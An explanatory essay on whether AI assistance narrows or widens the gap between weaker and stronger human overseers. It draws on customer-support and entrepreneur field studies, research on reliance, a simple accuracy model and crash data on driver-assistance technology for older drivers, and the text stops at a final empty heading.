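# Does AI assistance help weaker human overseers, or mainly those already competent?

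## What it means for assistance to help the weak or the strong

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what an AI system produces or does, and then accept it, correct it or stop it. An overseer is anyone who does this checking, such as a contractor who marks a chatbot's sentence as true or false, a doctor who reads a scan next to a program's verdict, or a driver who watches over a car that steers itself. Many overseers now have AI assistance with the checking, which may warn them, advise them, supply evidence or act by itself. Overseers differ widely in how well they check without assistance, and the same assistance can help one a great deal and leave another no better off, or worse.

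AI developers use human judgements for training, evaluation and monitoring (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). In training, a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, so a rater who approves a fluent but false answer rewards the model for it. In evaluation, developers use the judgements to assess how accurate or safe a model is. In monitoring, they use them to detect bad behaviour while the model is in use.

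The people who give these verdicts are often not specialists. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited raters to check facts through Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants. They screened the raters for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and their AI system was better at the task than the typical rater. Office work is moving in a similar direction. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) describe how a person's role shifts from doing the work to steering and verifying it when an AI agent writes the code or runs the analysis. They cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace use of ChatGPT involved work outside the user's occupation. This mismatch between people's skills and the work they check is the starting point for scalable oversight, the research field that looks for ways to let people supervise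 AI systems more capable than they are.

A person's unaided accuracy is the share of cases they judge correctly without assistance, and their gain is their accuracy with assistance minus that share. Assistance raises the floor when a weaker group gains more than a stronger one, so that the difference between them shrinks, and it widens the gap when the stronger group gains more. If assistance raises the floor, a developer can recruit overseers widely and rely on the tool to make up for what they lack. A tool that widens the gap helps the weaker overseers least, so the developer has to find or train better ones first. The average gain doesn't show who benefits, because an average near zero can result when half the group gains and the other half loses.

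### Three kinds of weakness

An overseer can be weak because an ability has declined, because they have not yet acquired it, or because the AI they oversee knows more than they do.

Some people need assistance because an ability has declined. An older driver may know the roads and the rules as well as ever but see less at night and brake later. Practice will not restore those abilities, so assistance has to substitute for them. Inexperience, by contrast, is temporary. A support agent in the first month on the job lacks knowledge that colleagues have, and good assistance may teach some of it, so that the agent later needs less help.

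Knowing less than the AI is a relative weakness. An overseer may be healthy, practised and clever but still have no independent understanding of the chemistry or tax law in the AI's answer. This weakness depends on the question and the AI system as much as on the person, and it affects more people, including experts, as AI systems improve.

The weaknesses differ in how far they damage a person's ability to judge the assistance, and this difference matters most for the rest of the argument. A driver with slow reactions can still recognise a false alarm a second later. A novice often cannot tell good advice from bad at first, but can learn to with experience. Someone who knows less than the AI has to assess advice on the subject they lack knowledge of, and may never find out which advice was wrong.

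### Two field studies with opposite results

There are two reasonable expectations about who gains, each supported by a different large field study. In both studies, people had to decide which of a language model's suggestions to use. An overseer with an AI adviser faces the same decision, although neither study concerns oversight in the narrow sense.

The case that assistance helps weaker workers comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 software company. Most worked in the Philippines and served small business owners in the United States, in sessions of about 40 minutes. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies and links to technical documents. It used OpenAI's GPT models, trained further on past support conversations in which those by top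 performers were labelled. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. Because the company had limited staff and budget for training, agents got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The economists could therefore compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who did not yet have the tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support agents with access to an AI tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The increase was 36% for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier skill. The top fifth had no increase, resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and left customers slightly less satisfied. The researchers analysed skill and experience separately. They ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction while controlling for time on the job, then ranked them by time on the job while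 controlling for skill. Both rankings showed the same pattern. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year on the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, and several of their findings fit this. The messages of low-skill agents came to resemble those of high-skill agents. Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more, from about 10% in the least compliant fifth to nearly 25% in the most compliant. When the software went down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced, so part of the gain was learning. The best agents had little to gain from a tool that had learned from people like them, and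 it may even have distracted them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that generative AI appeared to disrupt the workflows of top performers.

Weak performers tend to improve and strong ones to decline even when nothing changes, which could mimic this result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for that pattern in the raw data and found no strong sign of it. A larger problem with applying the study to oversight is that most of the improvement was in speed. The share of chats that agents resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The system also made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, which presumably spared agents many of its worst suggestions.

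In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found that an AI adviser helped stronger business owners in Kenya and hurt weaker ones. They recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to cybercafés, and the median owner was 26 and had been trading for a year. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get the adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned afterwards. The researchers surveyed revenue and profit three times before introducing the adviser and four times after.

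Otis and colleagues could not detect any effect over the whole sample, but when they split the owners at the median of earlier performance, the effect differed between the two groups. In the version that *Management Science* accepted, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while high performers may have done over 15% better. The two effects differ by more than 0.20 standard deviations. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-values are 0.02 for the loss among low performers, 0.02 for the difference between the groups and 0.09 for the benefit to high performers, so the benefit is the least certain of these.

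Low and high performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. A classifier given an owner's questions predicted the owner's group no better than chance. The groups differed in which of their roughly two dozen suggestions they acted on. Among low performers in the control group, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to the business. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising are generic measures, and they lose money if customers do not respond. High performers reported changes that suited their trade, such as another source of power for blackouts, or gaming accessories for rent in a cybercafé.

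This account is exploratory. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the losses to low performers asking harder questions. Past revenue is also a rough measure of judgement, since owners with more cash may have been able to afford better suggestions. Still, the account explains how two careful studies could disagree. Otis and colleagues argue that earlier experiments gave people narrow tasks on which the AI's suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad, which left little for the user to decide. When the advice is mixed, the outcome depends on how well the user can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Ma and colleagues group the wider literature in a way that fits this account, separating studies where AI acts as a leveller, as an amplifier of expertise, or as an inhibitor that slows experts down.

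Oversight belongs with the mixed pool. If the assistant were never wrong, nobody would need the overseer.

### Reliance and trust

Engineers studied how people choose when to follow a machine long before language models existed. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See begin with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not question a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See call the crew's error misuse and the mill operators' error disuse. Researchers who study AI advice use the term over-reliance for following the assistant when it is wrong and one would have done better alone, and under-reliance for failing to use the assistant when it is right.

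Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and say it should also have resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Both matter to an overseer, because oversight requires trust that rises and falls with the assistant's reliability in the case at hand. Someone who knows that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and trusts it to exactly that degree on every question, is right about its average reliability but cannot tell which fifth of the answers to reject.

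People who trust automation highly can still monitor it well. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%. People's statements about their trust also do not closely predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with actually following its advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Finding out who gains from assistance therefore requires observing what people do both when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.

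### A simple model of the gain

A little algebra shows when assistance must favour the weak and when it can favour the strong. The model is an illustration, not a published result. It covers yes-or-no questions, and it assumes that a person's errors and the assistant's errors are independent, meaning that the assistant is no more likely to fail on the questions that the person gets wrong. Four quantities describe the situation:

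- *h* is the person's unaided accuracy.
- *a* is the assistant's accuracy.
- *r* is the chance that the person accepts right advice after getting the answer wrong alone.
- *s* is the chance that the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of scoring *r* and *s* separately. Experimenters ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and ask again. The measured version of *r* is called relative AI reliance, and that of *s* is called relative self-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions.

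When person and assistant agree, nothing changes. On a yes-or-no question this includes the case where both are wrong, since they must then have picked the same wrong answer. Only disagreements can move the score. The person is wrong and the assistant right in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of cases, and the person recovers a fraction *r* of these. The person is right and the assistant wrong in a share (1 − *a*)*h*, and the person throws away a fraction 1 − *s* of these. Therefore

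gain = *a*(1 − *h*)*r* − (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *s*).

Suppose that weak and strong people have the same *r* and the same *s*. The weaker person has more wrong answers for the assistant to correct, which makes the first term larger, and fewer right answers for it to spoil, which makes the second term smaller. The gain from assistance falls by *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) points for each extra point of unaided accuracy, so the weaker person gains more unless both ignore the advice altogether. Assistance can widen the gap between them only if *r* or *s* rises with skill. The same arithmetic applies to one person over time, and it fits the raters in Jain and colleagues' study, who stopped gaining from assistance as they improved with practice.

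Suppose an assistant has *a* = 0.8, a weaker overseer has *h* = 0.55, barely better than chance, and a stronger overseer has *h* = 0.80.

| How they rely on the assistant | Weaker overseer: accuracy (gain) | Stronger overseer: accuracy (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Both have *r* = 0.7, *s* = 0.5 | 0.75 (+0.20) | 0.83 (+0.03) |
| Weaker has *r* = 0.3, *s* = 0.5; stronger has *r* = *s* = 0.9 | 0.60 (+0.05) | 0.93 (+0.13) |
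| Both defer fully: *r* = 1, *s* = 0 | 0.80 (+0.25) | 0.80 (0) |

When both people rely on the AI equally, the difference between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to 8.5. When reliance improves with skill, the difference grows to 32.5 points, although both people still do better than before.

For the gap to widen, weaker overseers have to use the advice much less well than stronger ones. The stronger overseer is wrong where the assistant is right in only 16% of cases, so even perfect use of the advice can add at most 0.16 to accuracy. The weaker overseer has 36% of cases to recover and only 11% to lose. If weaker overseers keep half of their right answers when the advice is wrong, the gap can widen only when *r* is below about 0.6, which means they turn down a large share of good advice. Such a widening is therefore as much a sign of under-reliance by weaker overseers as of good judgement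 by stronger ones.

People do sometimes rely on advice that badly. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic problems and an AI adviser that was right two thirds of the time, then compared each person's score with the score they expected. People who overrated themselves had an *r* of 0.27 and an *s* of 0.27. The figures were 0.58 and 0.41 for those who judged themselves accurately, and 0.65 and 0.67 for those who underrated themselves. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, 73% overrated themselves, compared with 11% of the highest-scoring quarter. If we replace the invented figures with the overraters' for the weaker overseer and the underraters' for the stronger, the model gives about 0.57 for the weaker and 0.85 for the stronger, a slightly wider gap than without assistance.

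That exercise probably overstates the link between skill and reliance. He and colleagues grouped people by their scores after seeing the advice. Anyone who handled the advice badly scored lower and so was more likely to be classed as overrating themselves, which means the grouping itself produces part of the result. After a tutorial that showed people their mistakes, *s* rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among those who had overrated themselves and fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underrated themselves. The tutorial may have made some people underconfident and others overconfident, but extreme scores on six questions would move towards the middle even without it.

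Raising *r* and *s* together is hard because what makes people accept good advice often makes them accept bad advice too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones, but they kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. The gain in accepting right advice appeared weakly among high-ability participants and not among low-ability ones. Resistance to wrong advice was also low in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where people overrode it 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them. These figures are only a rough guide to *s* because they aren't limited to people who started with the right answer.

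The model's least realistic assumption is that the person and the assistant make errors independently. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so the two are likely to fail on the same questions and disagree less often than the model assumes. This leaves the assistant fewer of the person's mistakes to correct, so anyone who can tell good advice from bad gains less. The formula also fits poorly when an assistant supplies evidence without a verdict, because the person has no advice to accept or reject.

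### Levelling by deference

Deference means taking the assistant's answer without checking it. In the model, this is *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, and everyone's accuracy equals the assistant's, here 0.8. The weaker overseer gains 25 points, more than under any other arrangement in the table, and the gap disappears. But all of the assistant's errors pass through, and a developer could get the same verdicts without paying a person. An overseer more accurate than the assistant, say at 0.9, would lose 10 points.

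Partial deference works in the same way. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong and switch to it in a fraction *d* of disagreements, whichever side is correct, then *r* = *d* and *s* = 1 − *d*, and the formula reduces to *d*(*a* − *h*). Each person moves a fraction *d* of the distance from their own accuracy to the assistant's. The weak improve and the gap shrinks, even though nobody has judged the advice. A person exactly as accurate as the assistant gains nothing from such switching, so any gain for that person must come from telling good advice from bad.

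A narrower gap between weak and strong overseers is therefore poor evidence that the weak ones have become better at checking. The evidence has to come from how overseers do when the assistant is wrong, and whether those who had the right answer kept it. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the assistance. Automatic emergency braking stops a car without waiting for the driver to agree. Its purpose is to avoid the crash, so it doesn't matter whether the driver's judgement contributed. But an overseer's verdict is useful only if it can differ from the machine's when the machine is wrong.

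## Crash-avoidance technology and older drivers

Modern cars carry devices that can make up for some of the abilities that decline with age. A rearview camera shows what is behind the car without the driver turning round. Parking sensors sound a warning as an obstacle gets close. Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead and applies the brakes. Researchers have compared the crash records of cars with and without these devices, so we can check whether older drivers, who have on average lost more ability, benefit more. Cameras and sensors seem to help older drivers most, but automatic emergency braking prevents a smaller share of their crashes than of younger drivers' crashes.

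### Cameras and parking sensors

*Effects of rearview cameras and rear parking sensors on police-reported backing crashes* (2017), by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared cars that had these devices as optional extras with cars of the same models that did not. It used crashes that police in 22 US states recorded between 2009 and 2014. Cameras reduced backing crashes by 17% overall, with reductions of 36% for drivers aged 70 and over and 16% for younger drivers. Despite its size, the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant, so chance could have produced it even if cameras help both groups equally. Press coverage often repeats figures of 40% and 15% from an earlier IIHS news release, *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016).

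The contrast was sharper for parking sensors. Drivers aged 70 and over had 38% fewer backing crashes with them, while younger drivers had 1% more. Cicchino's summary of the results calls the effect significantly larger for older drivers, but her discussion says the age groups did not differ significantly for either technology. The sensors came from only two carmakers. They cut backing crashes by 34% on the Buick Lucerne, whose owners tend to be older than most drivers, but had little effect on Mercedes-Benz cars. Cicchino could not tell whether the Lucerne's result came from its drivers, from the car and its sensors, or from both. Still, older drivers benefited more than younger ones from six of the seven systems she examined.

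In the IIHS release, Cicchino suggested why each device might help older drivers. They often find it hard to turn their heads, and a camera removes the need to. Distances also become harder to judge with age, and a sensor judges them for the driver. Both reasons are plausible, but crash reports do not record how far a driver can turn their neck. Police never hear about many minor backing crashes in driveways and car parks, so most of the crashes in the study involved one vehicle backing into another.

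A driver with a backup camera still has to look at the screen, notice the obstacle and brake. Cicchino (2019), in *Real-world effects of rear automatic braking and other backing assistance systems*, found that General Motors vehicles with a camera and sensors had 42% fewer backing crashes than vehicles with neither. For vehicles that could also brake by themselves in reverse, the reduction was 78%. She attributes the difference partly to drivers who do not use the camera and sensors or do not respond to them properly. The evidence on forward braking does not support the idea that systems that act by themselves are especially valuable to drivers who respond slowly, although her explanation suggests they should be.

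### How researchers measure the effect of automatic braking

Most of that evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator pool their data. Its 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, uses equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles sold in the United States. Analysts matched these records to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes.

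Crash reports do not record how far each car has travelled, so a group of cars may have few crashes because its technology works or because its owners seldom drive. PARTS deals with this by using quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates how much people drive by counting crashes that the technology should not affect. For automatic emergency braking, these are crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The more a car is driven, the more often this should happen, whether or not the car can brake by itself. The system is meant to prevent crashes in which the car runs into the vehicle ahead.

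Suppose that cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 30 times and are hit from behind 60 times, while cars without it have 80 crashes of each kind. The ratio of striking to struck crashes is 30/60 = 0.5 for the equipped cars and 80/80 = 1 for the others. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.5, so the estimated reduction in striking crashes is 50%. Having twice as many unequipped cars wouldn't change the result, because both of their counts would double. Researchers can make the same calculation within each age group to compare older drivers who have the system with older drivers who lack it.

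The method relies on the two groups of cars being otherwise alike, and they are not. In the January 2025 data, equipped cars struck another vehicle in 115,248 crashes and were struck in 364,432, while unequipped cars struck in 467,649 and were struck in 618,350. These counts give an odds ratio of 0.42, or a 58% reduction. PARTS adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the model year, which brought the reduction to 49%. The adjustment matters far more for lane assistance, which warns drivers who drift out of their lane and steers them back. For cars with the fullest set of lane features, the raw counts imply 40% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road, but the adjusted reduction is only 4%.

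### Braking results by age

PARTS's January 2025 study found that the benefit of automatic emergency braking falls steadily with age. The system reduced crashes in which the equipped car was the striking vehicle by 52.3% for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) repeats these estimates. *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), an earlier PARTS study covering fewer car models and states, found closely matching reductions of 42% at ages 65 to 74 (confidence interval 39% to 45%) and 34% from age 75 (29% to 38%). These intervals do not overlap, so the drop after 75 is unlikely to be due to chance.

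Insurance claims show the same order. Claims Journal (2021) reported that Kia drivers under 25 who had the Drive Wise package of assistance features made 57% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than drivers of the same age in identical cars without it. The reduction was 41% for drivers aged 25 to 64 and 31% for those over 65. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, found that EyeSight, a camera-based system in Subarus, reduced property damage claims by 15% across all ages but by only 6% for drivers aged 65 and over. It reduced claims for injuries to other people by 26% across all ages and 13% for the older group.

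The age difference is less certain for crashes that injure someone. In PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), automatic emergency braking reduced all striking crashes by 49.1%, those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%. PARTS let the effect vary with age only if doing so improved the statistical model enough to justify the added complexity, which it did for all crashes but not for either category of injury crash.

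That may mean that braking protects old and young equally well against injury crashes, or that there were too few such crashes to detect a difference. Equipped cars were the striking vehicle in about 115,000 crashes, but only 8,375 of these involved moderate or worse injuries. Braking prevented a smaller share of injury crashes when someone over 65 was in the vehicle, and this difference did pass the test, which favours the second explanation. A yes-or-no variable adds less complexity to the model than a set of age groups, so it probably passes more easily. PARTS cautions that other characteristics of the drivers who carry older passengers may explain the result.

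### Equipped cars in older drivers' crashes

The August 2026 PARTS study used the same data to calculate what share of the cars in each kind of crash had the technology, rather than to estimate how many crashes it prevents. Among cars that hit the vehicle ahead, 17.8% of those driven by people under 25 had automatic emergency braking, compared with 31.5% of those driven by people 75 and over. PARTS calls equipped cars overrepresented in older drivers' crashes of this kind.

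Older drivers in these data were more likely to have the system in the first place, so the figures do not show that it makes them crash more. Among cars that another vehicle hit from behind, 34.3% of those with the youngest drivers and 44.5% of those with the oldest had it. In both age groups, equipped cars make up a smaller share of striking cars than of struck cars, as we would expect if braking helps both, but the difference is smaller for the older group. The odds ratios are 0.41 for drivers under 25 and 0.57 for those 75 and over, or raw reductions of 59% and 43%. These reductions are larger than the adjusted estimates, which also show a larger reduction for younger drivers. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the two studies draw on the same vehicles and the same states' crash records.

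The finding on lane assistance is weaker. Cars with lane warning, lane keeping and lane centring were also overrepresented among drivers of 65 and over who left the road. The same conversion gives a raw reduction of 34% for the oldest group and 43% for the youngest. But the adjustments in the January 2025 study removed nearly all of a 40% raw reduction, so the nine-point raw gap between age groups could easily come from differences in the cars or roads. After making those adjustments, PARTS found no sign that the effect of lane assistance varied with age.

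These shares cannot show what caused the crashes. PARTS has data on what the factory installed, but not on whether the driver had switched the system on or whether it responded before the crash. The shares also don't account for differences in how, where and how much people drive, and their patterns can be erratic. Among cars that hit pedestrians or cyclists, the share with automatic braking for such crashes followed the share among struck cars at almost every driver age. The exception was drivers aged 65 to 74, whose equipped cars hit people less often than expected. PARTS has no explanation for this but suspects that the small sample may be responsible.

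### Relative and absolute benefit

The percentages so far are relative reductions, which give the share of a group's crashes that the technology prevents rather than the number. Suppose one group would have 10 crashes without assistance and another would have 6. A 40% cut prevents four crashes in the first group and a 50% cut prevents three in the second, so the first group benefits more despite its smaller percentage. The accuracy gain used earlier for overseers is an absolute measure, so the number of crashes prevented is the fair comparison.

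The 2026 crash counts allow a rough estimate for automatic emergency braking. For each driver age group, the table divides the number of crashes in which unequipped cars rear-ended another car by the number in which they were rear-ended, as a measure of how often these drivers hit the car ahead for a given amount of driving. It then applies the adjusted reductions to that ratio.

| Driver's age | Striking crashes per 100 struck crashes, unequipped cars | Reduction with automatic braking | Striking crashes prevented per 100 struck |
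|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 174 | 52.3% | 91 |
| 25 to 64 | 75 | 49.7% | 37 |
| 65 to 74 | 60 | 42.4% | 25 |
| 75 and over | 89 | 35.3% | 32 |

By this estimate, drivers aged 75 and over avoid more crashes than those aged 65 to 74, despite a smaller percentage reduction, because they hit the car ahead more often to begin with. The system therefore narrows the gap in crashes between these two groups. The oldest drivers still benefit less than those aged 25 to 64, but the difference is much smaller in crashes avoided (32 against 37) than in percentage reduction (35% against 50%). The baselines are raw counts that ignore differences in cars and roads, so the estimate is useful only for the broad pattern.

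The table also shows that the youngest drivers are by far the weakest at avoiding the car ahead. Drivers under 25 make up 24.3% of the drivers who struck another car in PARTS's data but only 11.7% of those who were struck. They gain most from automatic braking, in both relative and absolute terms. Across all ages, then, the technology helps weaker drivers more than the phrase "less effective for older drivers" implies. The exception is the oldest group, which has a high crash rate and the smallest percentage reduction.

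### Assistance at intersections

Older drivers have more trouble with crossing traffic than with the car ahead. *Older drivers*, Cox's overview of the research for IIHS, reports that crashes between vehicles at intersections made up 39% of the fatal crashes of drivers aged 80 and over in 2023, compared with 21% for drivers aged 16 to 59. Failing to give way is the most common error in older drivers' crashes. In a national sample of serious crashes, drivers aged 70 and over were also more likely than middle-aged drivers to fail to look, to look without seeing, and to misjudge a gap in traffic or another vehicle's speed.

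Several technologies address these errors. IIHS's *Intersection assistance tech shows big promise for older drivers* (2022) describes left turn assist, which detects oncoming vehicles when the driver signals a left turn and warns against turning if a collision is likely. Two more advanced features, which did not exist as products at the time, would depend on cars transmitting their position, speed and intended path to one another. They could warn of a vehicle hidden by a hill or another obstruction.

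Cox, Mueller and Cicchino (2023), in *Safety potential of crash avoidance features, improved headlights, and V2V-enhanced technologies*, estimated how many crashes such features might address by counting the US crashes from 2016 to 2019 that were of a type each technology could apply to. Intersection assistance was potentially relevant to 32% of the crashes of drivers aged 70 and over, 38% of their injuries and 31% of their deaths. It was 3.5 times as likely to be relevant to an older driver's death as to the death of a middle-aged driver (35 to 54). More conventional features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, applied to more of the middle-aged drivers' crashes.

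These figures measure potential benefit, because they count a crash as relevant if it happened in a situation the feature addresses, even if the feature would have warned too late or the driver would have ignored it. For example, every crash in which a car drifts off the road is in principle relevant to lane assistance, but PARTS found that lane assistance prevents only about one in twenty of them. Left turn assist also depends on a warning, so the driver must respond in time. The estimate is good evidence about where older drivers need help, and it sets an upper limit on what this kind of help could achieve.

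### Does assistance work best when it replaces a lost ability?

The results for cameras and sensors suggest that assistance helps most when it does what the person can no longer do. These systems give a driver with a stiff neck a rear view that other drivers could get by turning around. Automatic emergency braking helps older drivers least in percentage terms, although by the same reasoning it should help them most, because it brakes for people who brake late. Either something else limits their benefit, or slow braking is not the main reason they hit the car ahead.

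Young and older drivers tend to have different kinds of crash, which explains part of the insurance results. In HLDI's *Point of impact and claim size distribution for collision claims* (2014), frontal crashes made up a larger share of young drivers' claims than of other groups', while older drivers had a larger share of rear crashes, mostly at the corners of the car. If, for example, frontal crashes account for half of young drivers' claims and 30% of older drivers', a system that prevents half of all frontal crashes at every age would cut total claims by 25% for the young and 15% for the old, although it works equally well for both. This difference in crash types cannot explain the PARTS results, which count only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, or Cicchino's, which count only backing crashes.

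Older drivers may also have older and less capable systems, but the technology has improved too slowly for this to account for the difference between age groups. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says Older Drivers at Risk of Crash Fatalities* (2021) reported IIHS findings that they tend to drive outdated vehicles without important safety features. But PARTS included only cars from model year 2015 onwards, and among those, older drivers were the most likely to have automatic braking. According to PARTS, automatic braking prevented 45.5% of striking crashes in cars from 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% in cars from 2021 to 2023. Even if every driver over 75 had the earliest systems and every driver under 25 the latest, that would explain about six of the 17 percentage points between them.

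Drivers can switch many of these features off. IIHS acknowledges in *Insurance data show bigger benefits for young drivers from crash avoidance tech* that it could not measure how much each age group used them, and PARTS had no data on use either. If the system prevents 52.3% of striking crashes whenever it is on, and all drivers under 25 leave it on, then about a third of drivers over 75 would need to have it off to bring their figure down to 35.3%. That seems a lot for a feature that rarely intervenes, but no crash study rules it out. How far older drivers trust and understand these systems is a separate question, better answered by surveys and experiments than by crash records.

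The benefit of automatic braking also depends on where and when people drive. In the 2022 PARTS study, it prevented only 24% of striking crashes on roads with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 49% overall, and it did slightly worse at intersections. Drivers who cover few miles, as many older people do, drive a larger share of them in towns, which should reduce their benefit. The system also works less well in the dark and on wet roads, but many older drivers avoid night driving and bad weather, which should increase their benefit. PARTS tested each condition separately, so its results don't show how much of the age difference comes from where and when people drive.

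Another possibility is that older drivers hit the car ahead in situations that the system handles badly. PARTS suggests that other vehicles may more often move into their path just in front of them, leaving the system little time to react, but calls this speculative because its analysis did not examine what the other vehicle did before the crash. The system also depends partly on the driver. All the equipped cars in these studies also had a forward collision warning, and federal tests separately assess how well a car supports braking that the driver has begun. This support can help less if the driver responds late to the warning. However, the warning alone cut striking crashes by 16% in the 2022 study, and PARTS found no sign that its effect varied with age. Far fewer cars had only the warning, though, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

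None of these rival explanations fully accounts for the braking results or disproves the idea that assistance should match the lost ability, but the idea needs to be narrower. A device helps if it supplies the ability whose failure causes the crash, which need not be the ability that declines most obviously with age. Young drivers run into the car ahead unusually often, and automatic braking addresses that problem. Many of older drivers' serious crashes begin when they miss a vehicle or misjudge a gap at an intersection, and a system that monitors the car directly ahead does little to prevent those.

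### Why age is a poor stand-in for decline

All of these studies group drivers by age, because police and insurers record date of birth. None measured eyesight, reaction time or how far a driver could turn their head. Cox stresses that such abilities decline with age only for some people. Impairment raises older drivers' crash risk, but drivers aged 65 to 69 make the fewest insurance claims of any age group, and claim rates start to rise only after about 70. A category such as "65 and over" therefore combines some of the safest drivers with some who should probably stop driving.

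Older drivers also adapt to declining abilities. In an IIHS survey of 2,500 drivers aged 65 and over, those who reported problems with memory, vision or mobility were more likely to make fewer and shorter trips, or to avoid night driving, interstates, ice and snow. So the drivers with the greatest losses drive least and contribute the fewest crashes to the records. But some drivers don't adapt, including some with severe cognitive impairment. The older drivers in a crash database are therefore not a representative sample of those whose abilities have declined.

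Death rates can also mislead as a measure of driving skill. Fatal crashes per mile begin to rise at about age 70, mainly because, as Cox explains, an older body is less likely to survive a given impact. A device that prevents the same number of crashes at every age would therefore save more lives among older people without making up for any loss of driving ability.

An average over an age group can also hide a much larger effect among the people who need the device. Suppose that a third of drivers over 70 have trouble turning their heads, that they have a third of the group's backing crashes, and that a camera prevents 16% of the other drivers' crashes, the reduction Cicchino found for younger drivers. The camera would then have to prevent 76% of crashes among those who have trouble turning their heads to produce her average of 36% for the whole group. The one-third is invented, and a different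 share would change the result. Researchers would have to measure neck movement, vision and reaction time in individual drivers and compare their crashes with and without the device to find the true figure.

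## How declining, inexperienced and skilled drivers use and trust assistance

To learn what crash records leave out, researchers test individual drivers' eyesight, memory and reaction time, then watch them use assistance in a simulator or an instrumented car. Most of these studies are small, and few include drivers with serious impairments. In general, warnings help most when the driver can still respond quickly, while a system that takes over part of the driving can make the driver's ability matter less. Many older drivers prefer warnings, although systems that intervene prevent more crashes.

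### What the driver still has to do

A warning system leaves all the driving to the driver, who has to notice the signal, work out what it refers to and respond in time. Forward collision warning comes on when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, and lane departure warning when the car drifts. Slow reactions that put a driver at risk also delay the response to the warning.

A system that intervenes does some of the driving itself. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly and needs no input from the driver. Adaptive cruise control acts continuously, holding a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call the combination partial automation. The driver has little to do with hands or feet, but *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* explains that the driver must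 still monitor both the road and the system and take control when needed. This is the driving task most like overseeing an AI system.

Under conditional automation, the car drives and monitors the road itself, so the driver is allowed to read. When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a visual alert. The driver then has a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic, and steer or brake.

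### Warnings and the ability to respond

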